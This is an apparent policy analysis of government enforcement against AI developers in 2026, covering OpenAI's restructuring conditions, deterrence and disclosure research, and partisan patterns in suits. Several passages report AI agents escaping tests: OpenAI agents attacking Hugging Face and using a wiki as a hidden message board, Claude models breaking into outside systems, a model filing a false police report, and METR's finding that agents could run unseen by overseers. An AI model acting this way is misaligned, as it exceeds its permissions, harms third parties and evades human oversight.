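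OpenAI has met at least one of the conditions that outsiders can check. It had a year to appoint a second foundation director who does not also sit on the company's board, and it chose the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review by campaigners, calls this the bare minimum because the other nine of the foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards. It also argues that the agreement obliges the foundation to give the safety committee enough staff. The memorandum does not say that directly, but it entitles the foundation to reasonable help from the company's employees on request. The memorandum also does not require the committee to publish its decisions, so outsiders cannot reliably learn how often it has told the company to act differently.

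The agreement did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The committee's best-known power is to halt releases, and the agents that escaped were running on experimental models that OpenAI had not released. The committee also oversees development, so it could have demanded safer tests, but only if it had known that something was wrong. OpenAI says it didn't know until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

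After the attack, California Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Delaware followed with its own (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta sued in November and named the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant, but he brought the case under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law. Neither attorney general appears to have asked a court to enforce the 2025 conditions.

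The agreement may still give Bonta leverage over OpenAI. He said that he was relying on OpenAI's information being accurate and complete, and reserved all his rights. If his investigators found that OpenAI had misdescribed its safety practices during the review, he could argue that his promise not to object no longer held. A coalition critical of OpenAI has asked him to check, before the company sells shares to the public, whether it is keeping its commitments, according to a request published by Economic Security Project, a coalition member. A judge would be reluctant to unwind a restructuring on which investors had relied for a year, but the threat of a dispute just before a share sale could persuade OpenAI to accept stricter terms.

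### How the levers compare

| Case | Relatedness to the wider danger | Speed | Reversibility | Political bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE's denial order | Remote: false reports about staff discipline, against a fear of spying | 40 days after ZTE's admission | Lifted after 89 days | The president reversed it during trade talks |
| Huawei's listing | Remote: alleged sanctions breaches, against a fear of spying | Under four months after prosecutors announced charges | Officials can remove a company, but Huawei's suppliers had moved on and China had built substitutes | Trump linked the related criminal case to a trade deal |
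| Cruise's suspension | Close: poor disclosure of a crash, against a fear of unsafe cars | 22 days after the crash | Possible on paper, but Cruise never recovered | Little sign of it |
| xAI's turbines | Remote: air pollution, against a fear of the model | About a year before the county required a permit | Easy, with a permit and filters | Local leaders wanted the investment |
| OpenAI's conditions | Close: a charity's duty to benefit humanity, against a fear of unsafe AI | More than a year of review | Both sides must agree to end the memorandum | California obtained a promise about headquarters along with the safety terms |

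Officials acted fastest when they already controlled a permission and could point to a recent, specific instance of dishonesty. ZTE and Cruise both lost their permissions within weeks because they had misled a regulator or withheld information from it. An AI regulator with similar powers could act quickly over a false incident report. Without those powers, it would have to negotiate or sue.

A quick suspension can do lasting damage if the regulator turns out to be wrong. The suspension can be legally reversed, but customers, staff and investors may leave before then. An official who is unsure how dangerous a model is could limit the damage by suspending only the risky activity, such as testing the model's hacking ability on computers with internet access, and by stating in advance what the company must do to resume it.

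Regulatory powers with the vaguest standards are the most open to bargaining. Almost anything, including a trade deal, can bear on foreign policy, so a president can trade away an export restriction without having to argue that the company has become safer. California's permit rules set narrower standards, based on whether the cars were safe and whether Cruise had been honest, which left politicians less room to bargain. Most state attorneys general have to win elections, which exposes them to another kind of pressure. *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reports that a group linked to the AI industry paid for a wave of advertising in the 2026 primary for Delaware attorney general, whose office oversees OpenAI's conditions.

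Officials also lose much of their influence once they grant permission. Before October 2025, OpenAI needed Jennings and Bonta not to object. Now either would have to go to court and show that the company had broken its promises. The 2017 settlement with ZTE avoided this problem by approving the severe sanction in advance and suspending it, so the Commerce Department could impose it later without a trial. Attorneys general could ask for something similar the next time a developer needs their approval, such as a rule requiring it to stop a certain kind of test if it fails to report an escape within a few days.

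## Measured effects: deterrence, innovation and candour about risk

ZTE and Cruise changed their conduct after officials withheld something they needed. Officials who act on a lesser breach usually hope that other companies will take notice too. Economists have measured how much other companies respond, and how much innovation and information are lost through enforcement, but mostly in industries older than AI.

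### What one penalty does to the neighbours

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills had to report their water pollution every month, so violations could be seen whether or not an inspector had visited. For each fine, they compared the violation rate their model predicted across the state with the rate it would have predicted without the fine. They controlled for inspections, mill size and local economic conditions.

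One additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about 64% in the following year and 27% in the year after that. Just over 2% of mills were in violation in an average month, so the rate fell in the first year from about two mills in a hundred to fewer than one. Nearly all of the effect came from the regulator's reputation, since the fined mill improved only slightly more than mills in the state that had not been fined.

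The size of the fine mattered much less. Increasing a fine by 1% reduced violations by 0.11%, which implies that doubling it would reduce them by only about 7%. Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from formal notices and orders that carried no fine. These results are encouraging for a small agency, because a few modest fines may deter many violations. They are less encouraging for the attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 demanding that it stop certain tests.

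The mills reported their own pollution, and a mill that feared a fine had a reason to understate it. Shimshack and Ward checked whether reports changed when an inspector was present and found no signs of understatement. But only eight of the 23 authorities in the sample had fined anyone for the pollutants studied, so the result rests on a small number of regulators.

Publicity can deter violations even without a larger penalty. In 2009 the US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, began issuing press releases about employers that faced penalties above a cutoff, usually $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), by the economist Matthew Johnson, compared what happened after penalties just above and just below the cutoff. Employers on either side were much alike, so the main difference was the press release. After a press release, other workplaces within about three miles had 73% fewer violations, according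 to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to have the same effect as one press release. Injuries also fell, so employers were doing more than preparing for inspections.

In a later presentation of the work, Johnson (2022) reported that employers up to 50 km away improved, and that they improved more where local newspapers were strong. Employers did not improve where unions were weak, probably because bad publicity helps workers only if they have the power to demand changes. Researchers at an AI company have some of that power because rivals want to hire them, and large business customers have some too. But a press release about a privacy breach would mainly help both groups demand better privacy.

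### Why this supports pretextual enforcement only by analogy

Both studies count violations of the same law that officials were enforcing. The mills polluted less because they learned that polluting rivers costs money. A developer that sees a rival fined over privacy learns about the cost of privacy breaches, and in the worked example given earlier its cheapest response was to fix its paperwork and leave the core risk alone. Shimshack and Ward deliberately left out fines for paperwork and reporting errors, so their study cannot show whether punishing a mill's bad paperwork makes the river cleaner, which is much closer to what an AI regulator would want to know.

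Enforcing one rule can also move harm elsewhere. In *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution*, Gibson (2019) examined American factories in counties where federal law had tightened limits on air pollution. The ratio of their water pollution to their air pollution rose by 177%, and companies polluted the air more at their plants in other counties. An AI developer under pressure over its public products might similarly do more of its risky work on internal models.

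Evidence from Boston is closer to the pretextual case. In 1996, under a programme called Operation Ceasefire, police and prosecutors told the city's gangs that after any shooting they would enforce every law they could against the whole gang, including probation conditions and car registration rules. Braga, Kennedy and colleagues (2001) found that the monthly number of youth homicides fell by 63%. Killings were falling in many American cities at the time, and gangs were not randomly assigned to receive the warning, so the programme may have caused only part of the drop. Braga, Weisburd and Turchan (2018) reviewed 24 programmes of this kind and found that crime fell on average, but by less in the more rigorous studies.

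Ceasefire gave gang members a reason to stop shooting because they could not easily stop breaking every other law. A man who sold drugs for a living, for example, would find it easier to put his gun away. Officials had also announced beforehand that shootings would lead them to enforce those other laws, and they could see when a shooting had happened.

An AI regulator could copy this by announcing that any developer whose agents break into outside computers will face a full review of its privacy, export and permit records. That might deter break-ins, which victims can sometimes detect, but it would do little about a dangerous capability that nobody outside the company knows of. The announcement would also put the regulator's motive in writing, which a British court in particular might hold against the regulator. It would also give every developer a new reason not to report an agent's escape.

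### The cost in lost innovation

Italy's restriction on ChatGPT let economists compare programmers who had just lost the tool with programmers elsewhere who still had it. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Italian users' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians increased their use of tools for bypassing internet blocks.

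That early figure is a poor guide to the harm the restriction caused. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) expanded the sample to more than 36,000 users and found quite different results. Less experienced Italian programmers produced more and better code in the short term after losing ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the restriction also made it harder for investors and analysts to process information about Italian companies. These studies provide little evidence about the effects of a longer ban, since the service came back after four weeks.

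More evidence comes from studies of the GDPR, the privacy law behind Italy's order. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) covers mobile apps. Jia, Jin and Wagman studied investment in young technology companies, and Demirer, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues (2024) studied companies' use of data in the cloud.

| Study | Comparison | Result | Main limit |
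|---|---|---|---|
| Janssen and colleagues | 4.1 million apps in Google's store, before and after the law took effect in 2018 | About a third of apps left, and the entry of new ones fell by half | Developers everywhere sell to Europeans, so no group of apps escaped the law |
| Jia, Jin and Wagman (first version, 2018) | Venture deals in the EU and the United States | 17.6% fewer deals a week in the EU, and 39.6% less money in an average deal | It covers only the first months, when some investors may just have been waiting |
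| Demirer and colleagues | Cloud customers in the EU and the United States | EU companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing after two years | Storing less personal data was partly the purpose of the law |

Some of the apps that disappeared had few users or intruded on people's privacy, so losing a third of apps did not mean losing a third of their value. Janssen and colleagues still estimated a large long-run loss to consumers, mainly because some of the apps developers never built would have become popular. Jia, Jin and Wagman, writing with Mario Leccese, found in a 2025 follow-up on investment that American investors in particular had pulled back from European ventures.

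The GDPR applies to nearly every company in Europe, while a pretextual case targets one developer, so the case should have a far smaller direct effect, though its indirect effect could still be large. If one fine can change the behaviour of every paper mill in a state, one badly explained case can also deter companies from lawful work. Mill owners knew which discharges would get them fined, but a developer that suspects the stated charge is not the real reason for the case has to guess what to avoid.

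The losses in these studies are of little benefit even to people who fear a catastrophe and may welcome slower AI development. The losses fell on app makers, young companies and ordinary businesses that use data, which can rarely afford the computing power to train a frontier model.

### Safety reports as evidence

Deception cases could discourage developers from disclosing risks. Such a case must challenge something the company said, and a detailed safety report contains more to challenge than a slogan. Officials worried about catastrophe know about the danger largely because developers publish test results and admit to incidents, so losing that information could be worse for them than losing apps.

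Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, argues that incident logs and system cards (the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and safeguards) are starting to look like evidence. One of Brinsa's examples is a set of tests in which Anthropic told its Claude models that they had no internet access. Because of a setup error, the test machines were online, and three models used the connection to enter the real systems of three organisations. Consumer-protection lawyers look for this kind of gap between a company's statements and the facts, although Anthropic made these statements to a model, not to customers.

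Lawyers were already preparing AI companies for investigations in July 2026, when The National Law Review's *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators* warned that regulators would compare the companies' public statements with what their engineers and tests showed in private. It advised companies to back their safety claims with evidence, as a regulator would want, and to conduct a "privileged" risk assessment, which legal privilege may allow them to keep from investigators. A company that follows all of this advice may understand its own risks better while telling outsiders less.

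The best-known measurement of how companies react to such suits is *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009), which examined 827 class actions filed between 1996 and 2005 in which shareholders accused companies of misleading them. The study compared what each company told investors before and after the suit, such as its profit forecasts. Companies disclosed less after being sued, even though Congress had given honest forecasts extra legal protection in 1995. The study also found no sign that the information they disclosed was better.

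Shareholders usually sue after bad news, and managers whose business has become unpredictable might stop forecasting anyway. Rogers and Van Buskirk tried to allow for this, but they could not assign lawsuits at random. Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019) studied changes in the law that made suits easier or harder to bring. In *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, they found that companies issued fewer forecasts when the threat of being sued fell and more when it rose, and that the effect came mainly from forecasts of bad news.

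The two findings can both be true, because a company that has just been punished for its statements becomes careful about what it says, while one that expects shareholders to sue over hidden bad news has a reason to reveal it early. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the law punishes silence as well as false statements. Investors can often sue when a company conceals bad news and the omission makes its other statements misleading. The FTC, however, has held that pure silence is generally not deceptive. An AI developer that fears a consumer-protection case therefore has more to gain by saying nothing than a listed company that fears a shareholder suit.

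### How aviation collects bad news

In 1975 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, set up a scheme for pilots and air traffic controllers to report dangerous mistakes, but people were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports.

NASA removes names from the reports before sharing what it learns. The FAA promises not to use the reports for enforcement, except when they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA discovers a violation some other way, it will normally waive the penalty for a person who reported it within ten days, provided the violation was unintentional and the person has a clean recent record. NASA has received more than two million reports. Since people choose whether to report, the total does not show how often mistakes happen or whether the scheme made flying safer.

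In 2001 Denmark's parliament made reports of aviation incidents confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment, but also made it an offence not to report. Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Most of the increase came from incidents that would previously have gone unreported, since reports of aircraft flying too close together, which are harder to overlook, rose only from 15 to between 40 and 50.

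Denmark changed several rules at once, so we can't tell from the figures whether protection or compulsion did more. Together, they still do more than either would alone to address the worry that people will stay silent. The Danish scheme also keeps collecting information separate from punishing people, which US AI policy in 2026 did not. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which told AI companies in October to report rogue behaviour immediately and fix it. A developer that obeyed would be reporting its own failures to a body co-chaired by the official investigating it.

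### METR and the FTC

METR, a nonprofit based in Berkeley, California, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It says it aims to find out whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. METR does not sell a chatbot, and much of its work depends on what developers let it see.

It emerged on 30 September 2026 that the FTC's investigation of AI companies extended to METR, but news organisations described METR's role differently. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) presents it as one of the organisations under investigation and calls it a prominent safety watchdog. *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CBS News report that the agency planned to request information from METR.

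A witness has much less to fear than a suspect. The FTC Act generally does not cover nonprofits unless they work for their own or their members' profit, but the agency can demand documents from almost anyone who may hold useful evidence. METR makes more sense as a witness, since its files could show what the companies knew about their models. The FTC's first demands went only to Anthropic and OpenAI. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and also covered marketing materials. Curi (2026), citing a source, reported in *Scoop* that demands to outside AI organisations would follow. OpenAI responded that it would "engage constructively with the FTC".

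Even a polite request for METR's files could make METR's work harder, because a developer's lawyers may ask why the company should show its worst results to an outsider whose notes could end up in a lawsuit. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) illustrates what the public could lose. METR had concluded that agents used inside AI companies could plausibly set up a small group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not yet hide a large one from an active company investigation or keep it going against a serious effort to shut it down. METR said it could state these limits without the caveats that earlier projects had needed because its analysis was broad and its access deep. If developers gave it less access, it would presumably have to add those caveats again.

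The FTC can reasonably answer that if METR's records show a developer misled the public about a dangerous model, people have a strong interest in finding out. METR may have agreed to keep such information confidential, and a compulsory demand can reveal it. The agency could reduce the damage by seeking the records from developers first and demanding from METR only what they fail to produce.

### The lawsuit over slowing down

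Talking about risk exposed the companies to another kind of suit. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

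The subscribers are private plaintiffs with no evident wish to prevent a catastrophe, so their suit is not pretextual enforcement, but it could affect candour in the same way. Competitors who agree to hold back a product can break antitrust law even if they mean well. To win, the subscribers would have to prove an agreement, and US courts do not usually infer one merely because rivals made similar statements. Companies are generally free to campaign together for a law that would slow all of them down. A chief executive therefore takes less legal risk by asking for government limits than by offering to slow down if competitors do the same, though the offer may be more useful when no law is close to passing.

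A cautious lawyer could now see legal risk in almost anything AI executives say about danger. If they call their company's tests safe, a state may sue for deception. If they give a high estimate of the risk, advocacy groups may quote it in a suit to stop the company's next model, as some have already done with Amodei's estimate. If they propose that everyone slow down, customers may allege a conspiracy.

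### Silence without enforcement

Developers also kept quiet when regulators were doing little. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its model card, a summary of the model's testing and limits, only about three weeks later. The next month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose, fell from an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed the questions and the set of companies between the two years, so some of the fall may not reflect less disclosure. Most of the cases against developers over safety claims came later, so they can hardly have caused the fall.

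The same was true of agents that escaped during tests. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI apparently knew about this for many months before the public did. Constantin cites a Reuters report that the company's agents had already probed Hugging Face in May, two months before the attack that OpenAI disclosed. Both events happened before the FTC sent its demands. A company has ordinary reasons to hide an embarrassing failure from customers and rivals, though fear of a future lawsuit may also have played a part.

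Weak enforcement also rewards silence, because a developer that hides an incident loses nothing while one that discloses it gets bad headlines. Punishing only false statements may make this worse, but punishing concealment as well gives honest companies some advantage over their rivals. California is trying to do some of this in its suit over OpenAI's assurances about its testing.

Disclosure can also spread without a penalty. Brinsa writes that Anthropic found the three break-ins by its Claude models only in late July, after a competitor's disclosure prompted it to search its records. The earliest dated from April, and the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. If fear of a lawsuit had kept the competitor quiet, Anthropic might not have looked, and nobody else was in a position to discover the break-ins.

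### A study that could settle it

To measure the effect on candour, researchers would need a count of the incidents that companies did not disclose. California's investigators obtained one at OpenAI, which had made public only about a third of its 80-odd incidents. Independent auditors could do the same at every frontier developer.

A regulator could then choose some categories of minor incident by lottery each quarter and promise not to use companies' public reports about them as evidence of deception. If developers disclosed a much larger share of the protected incidents than of the others, that would show that fear of enforcement had been keeping them quiet. If the shares were about equal, officials could worry less about enforcement discouraging disclosure and look for other causes of silence. The lottery would have to exclude serious incidents, because the public needs to hear about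 those in any case.

If protection raised the share of incidents disclosed from a third to a half, researchers would need about 150 incidents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. In practice they would need more, because one company's decisions about different incidents are not independent. At the rate OpenAI's agents were escaping in 2026, a study of several developers might collect enough incidents within a year or two. The audit could also distort the result, since a company that knows auditors are counting its incidents may disclose more whatever the legal risk.

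A study of deterrence would be much harder to run. Researchers could count escapes per thousand test runs at one developer before and after a regulator acted against it over, say, a privacy breach, and compare the change with the trend at its rivals. But if the action also made the rivals more careful, the comparison would miss the effect that Shimshack and Ward found to be the largest. They could compare mills under 23 different authorities, whereas the few leading American developers all answer to the same FTC.

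## Selective enforcement and public acceptance

Suppose that 19 of 20 AI developers have each broken some privacy, consumer or permit rule, and that a state attorney general has enough lawyers for two cases. She can sue any two of the 19, and the statutes do not specify which. If she wins both cases, the judgments will show only that those two companies broke such rules, as 17 others also did.

The critique of selective enforcement applies even when every defendant is guilty. When almost every company has broken some rule, the choice of target decides who gets punished, and no statute governs that choice. Jackson warned prosecutors about this in 1940, and after *Armstrong* a defendant can rarely get the evidence to challenge it. Complying a little better than its rivals also does little to protect a company, which may be safer staying on good terms with the attorney general.

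Suing over peripheral violations makes it harder for outsiders to check how an attorney general chose which companies to sue. If she says she sued those with the worst privacy breaches, a journalist can compare the breaches. But that comparison cannot show whether she chose well if her actual reason was that she thought these companies were the most dangerous. To justify that choice, she would need evidence of the danger, which she did not think she could prove in court.

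### Whether politics affects who gets punished

Researchers have tested for political favouritism mostly at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They usually measure a company's political connections by its lobbying or by its political action committee's donations to candidates, which are legal within limits.

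*Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) found that companies with long-term political connections were less likely to face SEC enforcement and paid lower penalties when they did. Money helped most when it went to politicians well placed to put pressure on the SEC, or to lobbyists who had worked there. According to International Business Times, the study looked at companies that had corrected their accounts between 1996 and 2006, and an extra $1m in contributions over five years was associated with half the probability of prosecution.

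Companies choose how much to give in political contributions, so those that give more may differ in other ways, such as having better lawyers. Enforcement also changes what they spend. Steel's *Lobbying Against Enforcement* found that companies under SEC investigation raised their lobbying spending by about 32%. The same problem affects *Negation of Sanctions*, which found that among executives accused of fraud, each additional $10,000 a year in contributions was associated with 53 fewer days banned from running a company.

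Close elections allow a better comparison. Heitz, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*, studied companies that had backed candidates for Congress in races decided by less than five percentage points. Luck plays a large part in such races, so companies whose candidates won should resemble those whose candidates lost. The sample covered 4,805 company-years and contributions from 1980 to 2010.

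Companies with more winning candidates polluted about as much as those with fewer, and the EPA investigated them about as often, but they received fewer penalties under the Clean Air Act. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of winners was associated with about 4.4% lower total fines. That estimate implies that a company whose candidates all narrowly won would pay about 13% less than one whose candidates all narrowly lost. These percentages are rough because most companies paid no fine in a typical year and the estimate combines the chance of a fine with its size. The effect appeared weakly for ties to winning Republicans and did not appear for ties to winning Democrats.

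In *Partisan bias in securities enforcement*, Steel measured party loyalty more directly by tracking companies when control of the SEC changed hands. A company that became more closely aligned with the party in charge was about as likely to be investigated as before. But for a company that previously had an even chance of facing an enforcement action, a typical increase in alignment cut that chance by about 19% or 23%, depending on the method. Career staff can open investigations on their own, but political appointees have to approve enforcement actions. That would explain the difference, although the investigation result relies on the handover from Bush to Obama, and the enforcement result mainly on the one from Obama to Trump.

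State attorneys general bring most of the government suits against AI developers, and the evidence about them is thinner. Wiedemann (2022) also used close elections in *The Firm-Level Effects of Political Connections to State Attorneys General* and found that backing the winner lowered a company's chance of being investigated by three to six percentage points. In some versions of the analysis, the result was not statistically significant. Only 33 of the 230 elections in the data were decided by less than five points, and few companies that backed candidates in those races were investigated.

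Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017), in *Is the SEC captured?*, found that the SEC reviewed the accounts of politically connected companies more often, raised more issues with them and assigned more senior staff. This is hard to reconcile with a regulator that simply does what companies' political friends want, and more consistent with the finding that politics matters less at the start of a case than at the end.

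All these studies test for leniency towards friends. They do not show officials inventing reasons to pursue enemies, and none separates pretextual cases from ordinary ones. But a regulator who acts on a peripheral violation has at least as much freedom to choose whom to pursue as the SEC or the EPA, so there is little reason to expect less bias.

### Operation Choke Point

In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point. Fraudsters who take money from people's bank accounts need a bank to process the payments, so the department sent more than 50 subpoenas to banks and payment companies. It relied on a 1989 law, passed after hundreds of savings banks had failed, that allows civil penalties for fraud affecting a bank. Some of the cases were strong. Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina agreed in January 2014 to pay $1.2m over allegations that it had ignored clear signs of fraud by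 merchants whose payments it handled.

The controversy was about lawful businesses. In 2011 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, published a list of about 30 types of merchant associated with high-risk activity. The list included Ponzi schemes, but also payday lenders, gun and ammunition dealers, tobacco sellers and pornographers. Some of these businesses then lost their bank accounts and blamed the government. In a May 2014 report, Republicans in the House of Representatives accused the Justice Department of trying to choke off legitimate businesses it disliked. The FDIC withdrew the list two months later.

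Official reviews supported only part of the accusation. The Justice Department's ethics office cleared its lawyers of misconduct in 2015 and found that the evidence did not show they had improperly targeted lawful lenders. The FDIC's inspector general called the agency's role in the operation inconsequential and found no case, among the banks it reviewed, of officials using the list to pick targets. But some bankers told the inspector general they thought the FDIC wanted them to drop businesses on the list, especially payday lenders. A second report in 2016 found that FDIC officials had pressed three banks to stop offering legal but expensive loans against customers' expected tax refunds.

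Payday lenders sued the FDIC over Operation Choke Point and obtained internal emails. In one email, which Congress had already published, a regional director wrote that he could not stand payday lending and that it did not deserve any association with banking. In 2017 a judge denied the lenders a preliminary injunction, finding their evidence too weak to show a campaign against them. The FDIC paid nothing when the case settled in 2019, but it acknowledged that some employees had violated its policies in their treatment of payday lenders. By then the Justice Department had ended the operation and called it misguided.

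People still dispute how many lawful businesses lost their accounts because of official pressure. A bank may close a payday lender's account because a supervisor hinted that it should, or because the account is unprofitable and risky. Supervisors and banks talk in confidence, so the customer usually can't find out which. This secrecy makes Choke Point a worse model for an AI regulator than a lawsuit over a peripheral violation, in which the company sees the charge and can answer it. A developer would have no such chance if an official quietly asked cloud providers to reconsider renting computers to it. After *Vullo*, the official would also be taking a legal risk if her objection was to the developer's views.

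### Who was targeted in 2026

The table lists the main government actions against AI developers discussed so far and two further investigations. California's attorney general opened one into xAI in January, after its Grok chatbot produced sexualised images of real people, including children. The other began in June, when a coalition of attorneys general asked OpenAI for documents, according to *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* (Moon, 2026). By October, 42 states led by New York were investigating OpenAI over product safety and privacy, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

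| Officials | Party | Developer | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Democratic | xAI | Investigation, January |
| Trump administration | Republican | Anthropic | Supply-chain label, March |
| Florida | Republican | OpenAI | Suit, June |
| 42 states led by New York | Both | OpenAI | Investigation |
| Fifteen attorneys general | Republican | OpenAI | Letter, August |
| Alabama | Republican | OpenAI | Subpoena, August |
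| Delaware | Democratic | OpenAI | Subpoena, autumn |
| FTC | Republican leadership | OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Investigation, with subpoenas in October |
| Eight states | Seven Republican, one Democratic | OpenAI | Suits, October |
| California | Democratic | OpenAI | Subpoena in September, suit in November |

Eight of the ten attorneys general who sued OpenAI are Republicans. Republicans held 27 of the 50 posts in 2026, so ten states picked at random would include at least eight with Republican attorneys general about one time in 15. This is only weak evidence of a partisan pattern. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight October suits were coordinated, so they are closer to one decision than to eight separate ones.

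The investigation is much less partisan than the suits. It involves 42 attorneys general, and neither party holds close to that many of the posts. Steel found a similar difference at the SEC, where party mattered little in opening investigations and more in deciding whom to punish. The reason may be different in the states, where an elected attorney general makes both decisions. Some Democrats may be waiting for the joint investigation to finish before suing. Attorneys general of both parties sued Meta in 2023, in a coalition that also had 42 members.

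### How one power can serve opposite aims

The FTC has changed direction on AI, though the wording of its statute has not changed. In September 2024, when Democrats held the majority, it voted three to two to accept a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce customer reviews from a few keywords. The commission said some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, which might contain false information, but it did not allege that anyone had posted one. Rytr agreed to stop offering a review-writing service.

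On 22 December 2025, under a Republican chairman, the FTC reopened its case against Rytr and set the order aside. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) explains that President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the agency to review old orders and, where appropriate, cancel those that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC concluded that the complaint had never described a violation, because Rytr had neither written deceptive reviews itself nor had reason to know that its customers would use its output to deceive. It relied on a 2024 dissent by Andrew Ferguson, who had since become chairman. *The AI Enforcement Seesaw* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the FTC's consumer-protection director said it was inconsistent with the law to condemn a technology because it "potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

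The legal argument against the Rytr order was respectable, and two commissioners had made it before Trump returned to office. But it also weakens a case that a future official might want to bring against a model that could help a customer build a weapon. If a review generator is not unlawful merely because customers might commit fraud with it, the same presumably holds for such a model, and the FTC would need evidence of actual misuse or a false statement by the developer.

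Then on 1 July 2026 the agency proposed a new use for its power over deception. In a proposed statement approved by two votes to none, the FTC (2026) warned that companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort an AI system's answers to serve undisclosed ideological aims. The agency reasons that developers sell their models as accurate and objective, so customers reasonably expect the models to aim for that. A model's unintended errors generally do not count as deception. A developer can also protect itself by telling users clearly, outside the small print, that the system pursues other goals.

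The statement singles out Colorado's law on AI discrimination and says that such state laws may be invalid where they conflict with federal rules. Under the theory described in Inside Privacy (2026), a developer may adjust its model's answers because Colorado can hold it liable for discriminatory results when customers use the model, and the FTC could then call the adjustment deceptive. An executive order had directed the FTC to address such state laws.

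A Democratic commission could use the same theory against a chatbot whose owner had secretly tilted it to the right. Either commission could also use it against safety measures. A developer might train its model to give deliberately vague answers about dangerous viruses without telling users, because an open refusal would show attackers where the limits are. The developer would then be sacrificing accuracy for an undisclosed aim. The FTC has not proposed to attack such safeguards, and a court might not consider the omission important to ordinary customers. But an official who expands deception law to reach dangerous developers can't control how later officials will use it.

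### The partisan explanation and the innocent one

OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". Someone who suspects political motives can point to the seven Republicans among the eight attorneys general, and to the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic, in which Judge Lin found unlawful retaliation and the D.C. Circuit did not. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, which cites Reuters, the states also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, which a dispute over teenagers does not obviously require.

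But fear of AI would explain that request at least as well as dislike of OpenAI would. Simple favouritism also doesn't explain why Republicans would pick OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25m to a group supporting Trump in 2025. If donations reliably bought protection, OpenAI should have been one of the developers less likely to be targeted.

The innocent explanation is that officials went after the companies whose products or experiments had visibly hurt someone. ChatGPT is the world's most popular chatbot (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*), so it would probably produce the most complaints even if it were no worse than its rivals. The California Attorney General describes the later attack on Hugging Face as hundreds of agents acting together for about two and a half days, and says similar attacks on other databases and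 websites were then discovered. A Democrat in California and Republicans in Iowa and Alabama all responded to the Hugging Face incident, as one would expect if the incident was the reason they acted.

The attack on Hugging Face cannot explain Florida's suit or the coalition's request for documents, because both came before it. Alleged harm to ChatGPT's users can explain them. Anthropic's treatment is a better test of the innocent explanation. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs say that one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false report and that another got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. The FTC subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents, as the innocent explanation predicts, but none of the ten state suits names Anthropic. This difference in treatment is easy to justify so far, because Anthropic's known incidents seem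 less serious than the attack on Hugging Face and it has no record of harming teenagers comparable to what the states allege about ChatGPT. The difference would be harder to justify if one of Anthropic's agents did damage comparable to that attack and the same attorneys general did nothing.

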